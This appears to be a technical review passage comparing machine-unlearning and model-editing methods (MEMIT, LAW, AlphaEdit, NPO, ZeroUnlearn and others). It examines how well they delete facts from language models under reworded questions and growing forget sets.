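Gradient ascent and NPO, which have no key, lower the probability of an answer after the phrasings in the forget set. This affects other phrasings only to the extent that the model uses the same weights for them. Supervised refusal training teaches the model to decline certain questions but barely lowers the old answer's own score. If a reworded question doesn't trigger the refusal, the model can still give that answer.

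### MEMIT and LAW on thousands of facts

Wang and colleagues tested models edited with MEMIT and LAW on reworded prompts from zsRE and CounterFact. The unedited models answered only 46% to 70% of these prompts correctly. The last two columns below correct for this by dividing accuracy after deletion by accuracy before it. Wang and colleagues report only the uncorrected scores.

| Reworded prompts | Before deletion | After MEMIT | After LAW | Share left after MEMIT | Share left after LAW |
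|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, zsRE | 0.679 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 0.463 | 0.196 | 0.127 | 42% | 28% |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.697 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.506 | 0.262 | 0.149 | 52% | 29% |

The correction makes the most difference on CounterFact. With GPT2-XL, MEMIT left 42% of the model's original accuracy on reworded prompts, compared with 19% on the original wording. The uncorrected accuracies were almost equal, at 0.196 and 0.193, because the model could answer fewer than half of the reworded prompts before the edit.

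On zsRE, the edits held up much better. After MEMIT, GPT-J kept 3% of its ability on reworded prompts and 5.5% on prompts in the original wording. The study doesn't explain why the two datasets differ.

The corrected shares are approximate because a model can guess some answers even after deletion. If guessing accounted for five percentage points both before and after deletion, the share left after MEMIT on CounterFact with GPT-J would be 47% instead of 52%.

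The word-overlap score, QA-F1, looks even worse for MEMIT in one case. On reworded CounterFact prompts with GPT2-XL, it was 0.131 before deletion and 0.135 after, as if MEMIT had deleted nothing. A likely reason is that the edited model stopped soon after giving the old answer, because MEMIT had pushed it towards the end-of-text token. This would raise the scores of correct answers. If wrong answers scored zero, the average correct answer scored 0.28 before deletion and 0.69 after. Accuracy is the better measure here because it doesn't penalize extra words.

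LAW leaked less than MEMIT in all four cases, although its second stage depends on the wording of the prompt. On GPT2-XL, that stage removed 43% of the correct CounterFact answers that MEMIT had left on the original prompts and 35% of those on reworded prompts. On zsRE, it removed 89% and 80%. Most of the extra deletion therefore carried over to new wordings.

Wang and colleagues chose MEMIT for this test as the strongest baseline and left out every gradient method. Fine-tuning towards the end-of-text token (FT) would have been a useful comparison on CounterFact, where it had matched MEMIT on GPT2-XL with the same target. They also didn't report results on reworded prompts for Wiki-Latest, so the largest forget set in this test had 5,702 known facts, compared with 40,182 in the largest deletion.

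### AlphaEdit and gradient difference on 40 facts

Li and colleagues used GPT-4 to reword the questions in their forget sets, then tested both closed-form and gradient methods on Llama-2-7B. The scores below are ROUGE scores on the forget sets, so a lower score means less leakage.

| Method | 40 world facts: original wording | 40 world facts: reworded | 40 contract facts: original wording | 40 contract facts: reworded |
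|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Refusal ("DPO") | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The table leaves out gradient ascent, its KL variant, ROME and MEMIT. On the world facts, they scored at most 0.01 on reworded questions, but also at most 0.04 on the retain set.

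Li and colleagues call AlphaEdit the most robust method under rewording. Its score on the world facts was the lowest of any usable model, and rewording raised it by 0.06, compared with 0.12 for gradient difference. Proportionally, though, AlphaEdit's score rose by about three quarters and gradient difference's by two fifths, so AlphaEdit's advantage on reworded questions comes mostly from having deleted more initially. The sample is also small, since a rise of 0.06 on 40 questions is equivalent to fully recovering two or three answers. Gradient difference also did worst at this forget-set size.

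Li and colleagues don't report how the original model scored on reworded questions, but GRACE's score gives a rough estimate. GRACE is an editing method that stores its changes in a separate codebook, and it deleted none of the contract facts. It scored 0.80 on the reworded world facts, close to the original model's 0.82 on the original wording. If the original model would also score about 0.80 on the reworded world facts, AlphaEdit left roughly 18% of that score, gradient difference 53% and the refusal baseline 65%.

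More surprisingly, GRACE's scores on the contract facts fell from 1.00 in the original wording to 0.22 on the reworded questions, which suggests that fine-tuning had taught the model to answer little beyond the original wording. Gradient difference's score of 0.09 is therefore about two fifths of what the model could do before deletion, although it looks like near-complete deletion. AlphaEdit also scored 0.09, so it lost the lead it had in the original wording, though scores this low may come from chance overlaps between words.

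Writing a tailored refusal for each question reduced leakage for both AlphaEdit and WISE. This is an easy way to make an edit more robust if the developer wants the model to refuse rather than stay silent.

### Reversed and multi-step questions

Dahal and colleagues test a wider range of questions in GONE. The gradient methods trained on 180 direct questions, and the test added 305 reworded questions, 110 reversed ones and 317 that require two or three steps. A reversed question, such as "Which country has Paris as its capital?", gives the object and asks for the subject. A two-step question might ask for the citizenship of a film's director.

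The table below converts their forgetting scores back to ROUGE-L and divides by the score before deletion, so 100% means the method removed nothing.

| Share of original score left | Llama-3-8B: direct | Llama-3-8B: reworded | Llama-3-8B: reversed | Llama-3-8B: multi-step | Mistral-7B: direct | Mistral-7B: reworded | Mistral-7B: reversed | Mistral-7B: multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
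| Gradient ascent | 83% | 81% | 85% | 95% | 2% | 4% | 107% | 53% |
| NPO | 39% | 45% | 88% | 67% | 1% | 1% | 42% | 0% |
| Preference baseline ("UL-DPO") | 40% | 47% | 70% | 70% | 22% | 28% | 63% | 24% |
| AlphaEdit | 55% | 60% | 79% | 73% | 23% | 30% | 90% | 37% |

Rewording alone made little difference, raising the share by at most seven percentage points for any method in the table. NPO leaked less than AlphaEdit on reworded questions with both models, and on Mistral-7B it leaked almost nothing.

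Reversed questions were much harder to block. AlphaEdit left 79% and 90% of the original score. This is expected, because the edit responds to the key at the subject's name, which a reversed question doesn't contain. NPO has a similar weakness, because training lowers the probability of "Paris" after a question about France without directly changing the probability of "France" after a question about Paris. On Llama-3-8B, NPO left 88% of the score, more than AlphaEdit did. A developer using either method should add the reversed form of each fact to the forget set.

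The multi-step scores are harder to interpret. Suppose the deleted fact is the director of a French film, and the test asks for the director's country. The model can answer "France" because the film is French, without recalling the director, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the deleted fact survived. A wrong answer doesn't prove deletion either, because the method may have damaged another fact in the chain. Mistral-7B also scored only 0.418 on these questions before deletion, which left less room for the score to fall.

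Adding neighbouring facts to NPO appears to solve most of these problems. Leakage is zero on reworded questions for both models and 30% on reversed questions for Llama-3-8B. But the paper's main results and its robustness test also conflict on multi-step questions, where the forgetting score for Llama-3-8B is 1.000 in one and 0.223 in the other.

The gap between AlphaEdit and NPO was wider when the test used fill-in-the-blank sentences. For direct facts, AlphaEdit left 71% of the original score on Llama-3-8B and 56% on Mistral-7B, compared with 44% and 1% for NPO. According to the paper, training used only questions, so these results would show how well unlearning transfers to a new format. However, the heading above the results refers to unlearning with fill-in-the-blank templates, so training may have included that format.

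### Adversarial questions about famous people

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous people as deletion targets and tests what a model still knows about them with 13,131 questions. Of these, 3,268 are fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 are ordinary questions and 6,984 are adversarial questions, which use nine techniques such as asking the model to play a role or reversing the query. The benchmark supplies no text to unlearn, so the developer asks the original model to write about each person and runs the unlearning training on that text.

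Dahal and colleagues reproduce RWKU scores for four gradient methods trained with LoRA, but don't say how many people's facts each run deleted. Each share below is again the score after deletion divided by the score before it.

| Share of original score left | Fill-in-the-blank | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| NPO | 87% | 84% | 89% |
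| Preference refusal (DPO) | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Supervised refusal (rejection tuning) | 99% | 65% | 68% |

All four methods left most of the knowledge accessible. NPO, which did so well with Mistral-7B on GONE, removed less than gradient ascent in every format. In GONE, models are trained on the same direct questions later used to test them, whereas in RWKU, gradient ascent and NPO train on free text. For these two methods, even RWKU's ordinary questions therefore test whether unlearning transfers from free text to questions.

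Supervised refusal training removed more of the facts than the other methods when tested with ordinary questions, but it had almost no effect on fill-in-the-blank sentences, because the model had learned to decline questions and a sentence with a gap doesn't look like a question. Preference refusal training left similar shares of the facts in all three formats, possibly because it also makes the old answer less likely.

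Jin and colleagues conclude that fill-in-the-blank and adversarial questions recover more deleted knowledge than ordinary questions do. The gaps shrink but remain after correcting for the original model's scores. After gradient ascent, the model scored 67.0 on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 53.2 on ordinary questions, a gap of 14 points, but the original model already had a gap of ten points. They also report that deleting a batch of people was significantly harder than deleting one and could make the model collapse.

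Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, extended the RWKU tests and measured the probability of the correct answer instead of word overlap (ROUGE). Supervised refusal training lowered that probability by 58% on ordinary questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 5% on multiple-choice questions. Gradient ascent lowered it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple-choice questions. The 34% drop is compatible with refusal training's near-zero effect on fill-in-the-blank ROUGE, because an answer can lose a third of its probability and still be the most likely one.

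Ye and colleagues explain the multiple-choice results using Stephen King's birth year. Training may suppress "1947", but the correct multiple-choice answer is a letter such as "A", which training never suppressed. The percentages exaggerate the failure somewhat, because with four options a model without the fact would still give the right letter a probability of about 25%. Even perfect deletion could therefore lower that probability by only about 75%, but refusal training's 5% reduction is still a small part of that.

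Their proposed solution, ROCR, is a rank-one edit that makes the model treat one person as another, such as Stephen King as Donald Trump. It takes seconds and involves no training. Because the edit acts on the person's name, it should work for any question format that includes the name, and Ye and colleagues report that it makes the model forget more than the usual gradient methods do. But the edit applies to every fact about King, so a developer can't use it to delete his birth year and keep his profession.

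### Which wordings to include

Some wordings expose more than others. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared types of English paraphrase after unlearning with SimNPO, counting how often the model gave the correct answer a higher probability under one type than under another. Questions with a modal verb, such as "can" or "might", ranked first, winning 67.6% of comparisons. They had also ranked first before unlearning, with 77.7%, so SimNPO reduced their lead. Changes to word order ranked last among the nine ranked types, at 41.7%. These win rates rank the paraphrases but don't measure how much leaked.

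A developer could run unlearning on several wordings of each fact, but five wordings would take about five times as much computation per epoch as one, and a list of triples provides only one. The wordings that the model originally learned from also affect unlearning. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on either one description of each fact or several, then applied two unlearning algorithms. In 44 of 48 comparisons, unlearning was at least as effective when the model had learned from several descriptions as when it had learned from one. This is encouraging for facts from pretraining, which a model has often seen in many forms, but the experiment tested only fine-tuned facts.

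A model that fails every reworded question may still retain traces of the fact in its internal states. Shankar and colleagues found that none of the method families they reviewed achieved true forgetting.

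## Which approach degrades faster as the forget set grows, and why?

Gradient-based deletion without a retain set degrades faster than closed-form deletion. When the list of facts is long, gradient ascent and plain fine-tuning often make the model unusable. Closed-form edits usually leave it usable, but they remove fewer of the targeted facts and do more damage to similar facts. NPO with a retain loss may hold up much better than plain ascent, but nobody seems to have tested it on tens of thousands of separate facts.

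### From 1,212 facts to 40,182

The LAW study has the largest forget sets. The table shows the share of known facts left after MEMIT, LAW and SeUL (gradient ascent on the answer only), using the appendix figures for LAW on GPT-J.

| Model and list | Known facts | λ for MEMIT | Left after MEMIT | Left after LAW | Left after SeUL | Log perplexity after SeUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, zsRE | 1,212 | 20,000 | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2.7 |
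| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 3,680 | 20,000 | 19% | 11% | 0% | 10.8 |
| GPT2-XL, Wiki-Latest | 26,896 | 100,000 | 30% | 19% | 0% | 97.0 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 1,951 | 50,000 | 6% | 5% | 74% | 2.3 |
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 5,702 | 100,000 | 21% | 9% | 54% | 2.3 |
| GPT-J, Wiki-Latest | 40,182 | 100,000 | 25% | 14% | 0% | 121.9 |

In each half of the table, MEMIT and LAW delete less completely as the list of facts grows. SeUL deletes everything on the longest list, but only by destroying the model. On GPT-J, log perplexity after SeUL hardly changes between the first two lists and then jumps to 122, so a developer who tested SeUL on 5,702 facts would have had no warning of the collapse.

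SeUL failed partly because of how long it trained. Wang and colleagues used the same number of epochs for every list, and stopping once the facts were gone might have done less damage.

The trend for MEMIT is also less clear than it looks, because the dataset changes along with the size, and often $\lambda$ does too. Two pairs of rows have the same $\lambda$ within each pair. On GPT2-XL, going from zsRE to CounterFact triples the number of facts and raises MEMIT's residual accuracy by 15 percentage points. On GPT-J, going from CounterFact to Wiki-Latest multiplies the number of facts by seven but raises residual accuracy by only five points. If size were the main cause, the second increase should have been larger. CounterFact is probably harder to delete than zsRE, and the effect of size alone may be modest.

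### Why edits to one matrix interfere

MEMIT changes only a few matrices, and each takes an input vector, called a key, with a fixed number of entries. A key has 6,400 entries in GPT2-XL and 16,384 in GPT-J, so a developer can freely choose one matrix's outputs for at most that many linearly independent keys. Those outputs then determine the output for every other key. If keys had two entries, for example, a developer could choose any outputs for $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, but the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ would have to be 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second.

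The number of known facts in Wiki-Latest is about 4.2 times this limit for GPT2-XL and 2.5 times for GPT-J. The other two lists are below the limit for both models. The largest insertion by Meng and colleagues, who put 10,000 facts into GPT-J, is also below it.

The least-squares formula shows what happens above the limit, although Wang and colleagues don't work this out. With $K_e$ for the unwanted keys and $R$ for the movements they still need, the edit moves the outputs by

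$$\Delta K_e = RH, \qquad H = K_e^T(KK^T + K_eK_e^T)^{-1}K_e$$

The diagonal entry $H_{ii}$ is the fraction of fact $i$'s movement that its own target supplies. The other entries measure how much of one fact's movement spills over to another. The diagonal entries always add up to less than the key length $d_k$, so for $n$ facts

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H_{ii} < \frac{d_k}{n}$$

On Wiki-Latest this bound is 24% for GPT2-XL and 41% for GPT-J. In GPT2-XL, a fact's own target can therefore move its output less than a quarter of the way on average, and the rest of the change has to come from spillover.

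Spillover mostly harms insertion, because each fact needs a different new answer. Deletion is easier because every fact has the same end-of-text target. If the required movements point in similar directions, the edit for each fact also helps delete the others. In the earlier worked example, three facts had the same key and target. Each supplied a quarter of the required movement, so together they covered three quarters of it.

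MEMIT's results fit this account. It removed about 18,900 facts from GPT2-XL and 30,000 from GPT-J, in both cases more than the key length. But the shared target may not fully explain these results. Facts about the same person share a key, so the lists contain fewer distinct keys than facts. MEMIT also edits several layers. The six it edits in GPT-J have 98,304 key entries in total, though the keys for one subject probably carry similar information in each layer. The movements also differ, because MEMIT searches for a separate vector for each fact and may need to cancel a different old answer each time.

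Spillover also reaches facts that should stay. The edit shifts the output for a retained fact with key $k$ by $RK_e^T(KK^T + K_eK_e^T)^{-1}k$. Because the deleted facts share a target, contributions from similar keys tend to add up and push the retained fact towards end-of-text, whereas unrelated movements would partly cancel. The shared target makes a long list easier to delete but probably puts similar retained facts at greater risk.

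Once the unwanted keys span all the input directions, they share every direction with other keys. The key covariance still protects directions that are common in ordinary text, but it does little to protect facts about an obscure person whose key resembles those of thousands of deleted people, because text about that person contributes little to the covariance.

### ZeroUnlearn has a stricter limit

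The closed-form version of ZeroUnlearn (Lin et al., ICML 2026) suits only small forget sets, again because the number of dimensions is limited. The matrix $D$, which multiplies a layer's weights $W_0$, has to remove the old outputs and steer the unwanted keys towards a neutral target.

Let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the old outputs $W_0K_e$. The matrix $P = I - UU^T$ removes those directions from whatever vector it multiplies. The solution is

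$$D = P(A + W_0)W_0^T\left(W_0(B+I)W_0^T\right)^{-1}$$

where $A = V_eK_e^T + W_0KK^T$ collects the wanted outputs, $B = K_eK_e^T + KK^T$ collects the keys, and $V_e$ holds the neutral targets. Lin and colleagues estimate the ordinary keys $K$ from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. With $R = V_e - W_0K_e$ as before, the formula rearranges to

$$D = P\left(I + RK_e^TW_0^T\left(W_0(B+I)W_0^T\right)^{-1}\right)$$

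The bracket is a least-squares correction much like MEMIT's, and $P$ then removes the old directions from the result.

This removal affects every input to the layer, including ordinary text. Suppose a layer has three outputs and the unwanted fact produces $(1,0,0)$. After the projection, the first output is always zero, so an ordinary output of $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ becomes $(0, 0.8, 0)$ before any correction. AlphaEdit's projection works on the keys instead, and is meant to leave ordinary outputs unchanged.

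If the outputs have $d$ entries and the forget set has $n$ facts, the projection leaves at least $d - n$ dimensions. Lin and colleagues find this reassuring for small forget sets, where $n$ is tiny compared with $d$, but the guarantee weakens as $n$ grows. The outputs have 3,072 entries in Llama-3.2-3B, so 1,000 facts could remove almost a third of the dimensions. In GPT2-XL they have only 1,600, and the 26,896 known facts in Wiki-Latest would almost certainly span all of them, which would make both $P$ and the edited matrix zero.

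For larger sets, Lin and colleagues propose ZeroUnlearn-GD, which adds a change to the weights instead of multiplying them. It penalizes old outputs instead of strictly removing them and, like AlphaEdit, restricts the change to directions in which ordinary keys have almost no component. It has no $d - n$ limit on its outputs. They compute the change with gradient descent to avoid the $d^2 \times d^2$ inversion mentioned earlier.

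That inversion looks avoidable. If $X$ is the restricted weight change, their condition for the best solution reduces to

$$QXH' + X = Z$$

where $Q$ and $H'$ are symmetric matrices built from the old outputs and the unwanted keys, and $Z$ depends on the targets. In the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of $Q$ and $H'$, each entry of the solution is simply $X_{ij} = Z_{ij}/(1 + q_ih_j)$, where $q_i$ and $h_j$ are the eigenvalues. Finding these takes ordinary matrix decompositions of about the size MEMIT already handles. The move to gradient descent is therefore poor evidence that closed-form deletion can't scale.

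### Results on 1,000 facts

Lin and colleagues compared ZeroUnlearn-GD with other methods on 1,000 facts. The table gives their scores for CounterFact. "Similar" refers to related facts that the model should retain. The fine-tuning baseline trains the model towards a new target.

| 1,000 facts | Llama-3.2-3B: deleted | Llama-3.2-3B: reworded | Llama-3.2-3B: similar | Llama-3.2-3B: perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B: deleted | Llama-3.1-8B: reworded | Llama-3.1-8B: similar | Llama-3.1-8B: perplexity |
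|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 12.9 | 27.7 | 22.5 | 23.4 | 7.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | over 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | over 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 275.3 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 12.8 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 19.5 | 7.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 12.8 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 13.3 | 7.9 |

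ZeroUnlearn-GD deletes the most of any method that keeps the model fluent, but it also does the most damage to similar facts. On those facts, it keeps about 60% of the original score with the smaller Llama and 57% with the larger one, while MEMIT keeps 86% and 84%. AlphaEdit is between the two on both deletion and damage, so the results show more of a trade-off than a clear winner.

These forget sets contain far fewer known facts than their size suggests. Lin and colleagues define the score on deleted facts as the average probability of the old answer, but every CounterFact score for the 1,000 facts is a multiple of 0.1%, as expected if they had counted correct answers instead. If they did, Llama-3.2-3B knew only 221 of the facts before deletion, less than a fifth of the number in the LAW study's shortest list.

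MEMIT's results also vary widely by model. With the same number of CounterFact facts, it left 62% of the original score on Llama-3.2-3B, 19% on Llama-3.1-8B and 5% on Qwen-3-4B. That range is wider than the total rise across the three lists in the LAW study.

Some of the baselines may not have worked properly. ROME left Llama-3.2-3B with a score of 21.9 and a perplexity of 12.9, as if it had changed nothing, although in other studies it damages models after a few dozen edits. On zsRE, even ZeroUnlearn-GD reduced the score only from 33.8 to 25.3. MEMIT reduced it only to 29.8, whereas Wang and colleagues had used MEMIT to remove 95% of the known zsRE facts from GPT2-XL. The scoring could explain part of this difference. If the test supplies the start of an answer and checks whether the model continues it correctly, blocking the first word won't prevent a correct continuation.

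### The same test at two sizes

The best evidence on the effect of forget-set size comes from comparing results that Lin and colleagues report separately. They tested most of the same methods on Qwen-3-4B with 50 CounterFact facts and again with 1,000. The 50-fact scores are averages over ten random samples.

| Qwen-3-4B | 50 facts: deleted | 50 facts: similar | 50 facts: perplexity | 1,000 facts: deleted | 1,000 facts: similar | 1,000 facts: perplexity |
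|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 14.4 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.8 | 0.6 | over 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | over 1,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 714.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.8 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 0.7 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | 12.5 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 11.0 | 13.0 |

Fine-tuning leaves the model usable after deleting 50 facts but ruins it at 1,000. MEMIT and AlphaEdit delete about as much at both sizes and lose roughly 1.5 points on similar facts. Gradient ascent already fails at 50 facts, so its collapse here doesn't depend on a large forget set.

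Lin and colleagues gave every method only the facts to be deleted, so neither gradient baseline used a retain set. Fine-tuning also did much better on zsRE, where perplexity on Qwen-3-4B rose from 12.0 after 50 facts to 12.5 after 1,000. It removed only about a fifth of the original score there, so it had disturbed the model much less.

Lin and colleagues also varied the size of the forget set for closed-form ZeroUnlearn on Llama-3.2-3B.

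| Facts | CounterFact: deleted | CounterFact: reworded | CounterFact: similar | CounterFact: perplexity | zsRE: deleted | zsRE: similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 24.8 | 28.5 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| 500 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 8.5 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 20.5 |

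On CounterFact, the model's recall of similar facts degrades first. Most of that loss occurs by the time the forget set reaches 50 facts, long before the projection runs short of dimensions. Deletion becomes less complete only beyond 200 facts. On zsRE, the scores for deleted and similar facts keep falling together, so the extra forgetting looks like general damage.

At 1,000 CounterFact facts, the gradient-descent version scores better than the closed-form version on all four measures. The two versions solve different problems, so this doesn't show that gradient descent is the better solver.

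The study's comparison with NPO provides little evidence about the effect of a growing forget set, since it appears to have used only 50 facts. NPO left a CounterFact score of 17.0 when it trained three layers and 16.4 when it trained the whole model, compared with 0.4 for ZeroUnlearn. Perplexity barely rose in either case, which suggests that the training was too weak. On the easiest level of RWKU, the test about famous people, training the whole model with NPO reduced the score from 39.7 to 35.9, almost the same as ZeroUnlearn's 35.7.

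### How far has NPO scaled?

NPO should handle a large forget set better than gradient ascent, because its gradient shrinks on facts the model can no longer recall, so most of the gradient comes to be from facts it still can. NPO can also change every weight in the model, so it isn't limited by the key length of a few layers, though facts still share weights.

The evidence on TOFU supports this up to a point. Zhang and colleagues claim that NPO-based methods were the first to give reasonable results when forgetting half or more of the TOFU training data, whereas earlier methods already struggled with 10%. Half of TOFU is 2,000 questions, more than the number of known zsRE facts that Wang and colleagues deleted from either model. But these questions cover only 100 invented authors, and the model learned about them in one recent round of fine-tuning. The developer also has an ideal retain set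 in the other half of the data, which has the same style and format. Someone deleting facts learned in pretraining would have to build a retain set without knowing which other facts were at risk.

*MUSE*, a benchmark by Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), gives less favourable results. It tests eight unlearning methods, including NPO with a retain loss, on models with 7 billion parameters. The models lost more utility as the researchers enlarged a forget set of news articles from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens. Utility also declined when unlearning requests arrived one after another. At 20 tokens per fact, GPT-J's part of Wiki-Latest would come to about 0.8 million tokens, a comparable amount of text, but news articles contain fewer separate facts per token because they repeat themselves and include a lot of text that states no separate fact.

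### Thousands of edits in sequence

Editing researchers have tested long sequences of edits much more thoroughly, but almost always to insert facts. Lyu et al. and Gupta et al. each made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, so 50% is a very poor score. Fluency falls when the model repeats itself.

| After 10,000 insertions | Source | Success | Reworded | Similar facts | Fluency |
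|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Lyu and colleagues | 49.7% | 49.2% | 51.5% | 389 |
| AlphaEdit | Lyu and colleagues | 66.8% | 58.3% | 51.8% | 490 |
| AlphaEdit | Gupta and colleagues | 72.7% | 63.4% | 52.9% | 466 |
| Fine-tuning | Lyu and colleagues | 94.0% | 84.1% | 38.2% | 402 |
| ENCORE | Gupta and colleagues | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% | 524 |
| EvoEdit | Lyu and colleagues | 98.3% | 91.2% | 63.9% | 614 |

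AlphaEdit's success rate was 98.9% after 2,000 edits and fell by about a third over the next 8,000. The rate for EvoEdit, which updates its projection after every batch, fell only from 99.7% to 98.3%. Fine-tuning inserted more facts than AlphaEdit or ENCORE but did the most damage to similar facts. The fine-tuning was an ordinary baseline, so a carefully tuned version might do better.

Later edits partly overwrite earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues rechecked the first 100 facts after making 2,000 edits one at a time. Accuracy on those facts had dropped by 53% with AlphaEdit and 2% with EvoEdit. Scores on standard language tests collapsed after about 400 single edits with ROME and about 800 with MEMIT.

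Gupta and colleagues trace much of the damage to growth in the norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the norm had roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and grown more than tenfold with MEMIT. Each layer adds its output to the model's state, so a much larger output outweighs the rest. Before editing, the MLP block in layer 8 supplied about 1% of the total size of these outputs. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and the five layers edited by MEMIT together supplied 85%.

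ENCORE limits this growth by adding a penalty on the size of the weight change, which keeps the solution in closed form:

$$\Delta = RK_e^T\left(KK^T + K_eK_e^T + \lambda_nI\right)^{-1}$$

Here $\lambda_n$ sets the strength of the penalty. On Llama-3-8B, the penalty alone raised MEMIT's success rate from 49.7% to 85.7%. ENCORE adds the early stopping described earlier, which raises the rate to 88.8%, and Gupta and colleagues report no noticeable loss on six language tasks.

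MEMIT's success rate at scale also depends heavily on the model. After the same 10,000 insertions, unmodified MEMIT had a success rate of 94.0% on GPT2-XL, 81.0% on Llama-2-7B and 49.7% on Llama-3-8B. The LAW study measured a slow decline, but one of its two models was GPT2-XL, so newer models may degrade faster.

EvoEdit should eventually reach the capacity limit, because every batch uses up some of the 14,336 key directions in each edited layer of Llama-3-8B. Ten thousand unrelated keys would use up most of them. The high success rate suggests that many keys shared directions, or that some fell below the method's cutoff, but a list of 40,000 facts would be a harder test.

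Deletions may last longer than these insertion results suggest, because a later edit that disturbs a deleted fact will rarely restore the old answer, whereas one that disturbs an inserted fact can lose the new answer. Successive deletions also share a target, so earlier batches may already have moved the next batch part of the way towards it. But the same accumulation could make the whole model more likely to end its text too soon, and growing matrices would overwhelm the output of other layers whatever the edits were for. Nobody seems to have tested EvoEdit or ENCORE on thousands of deletions to find out which effect is stronger.
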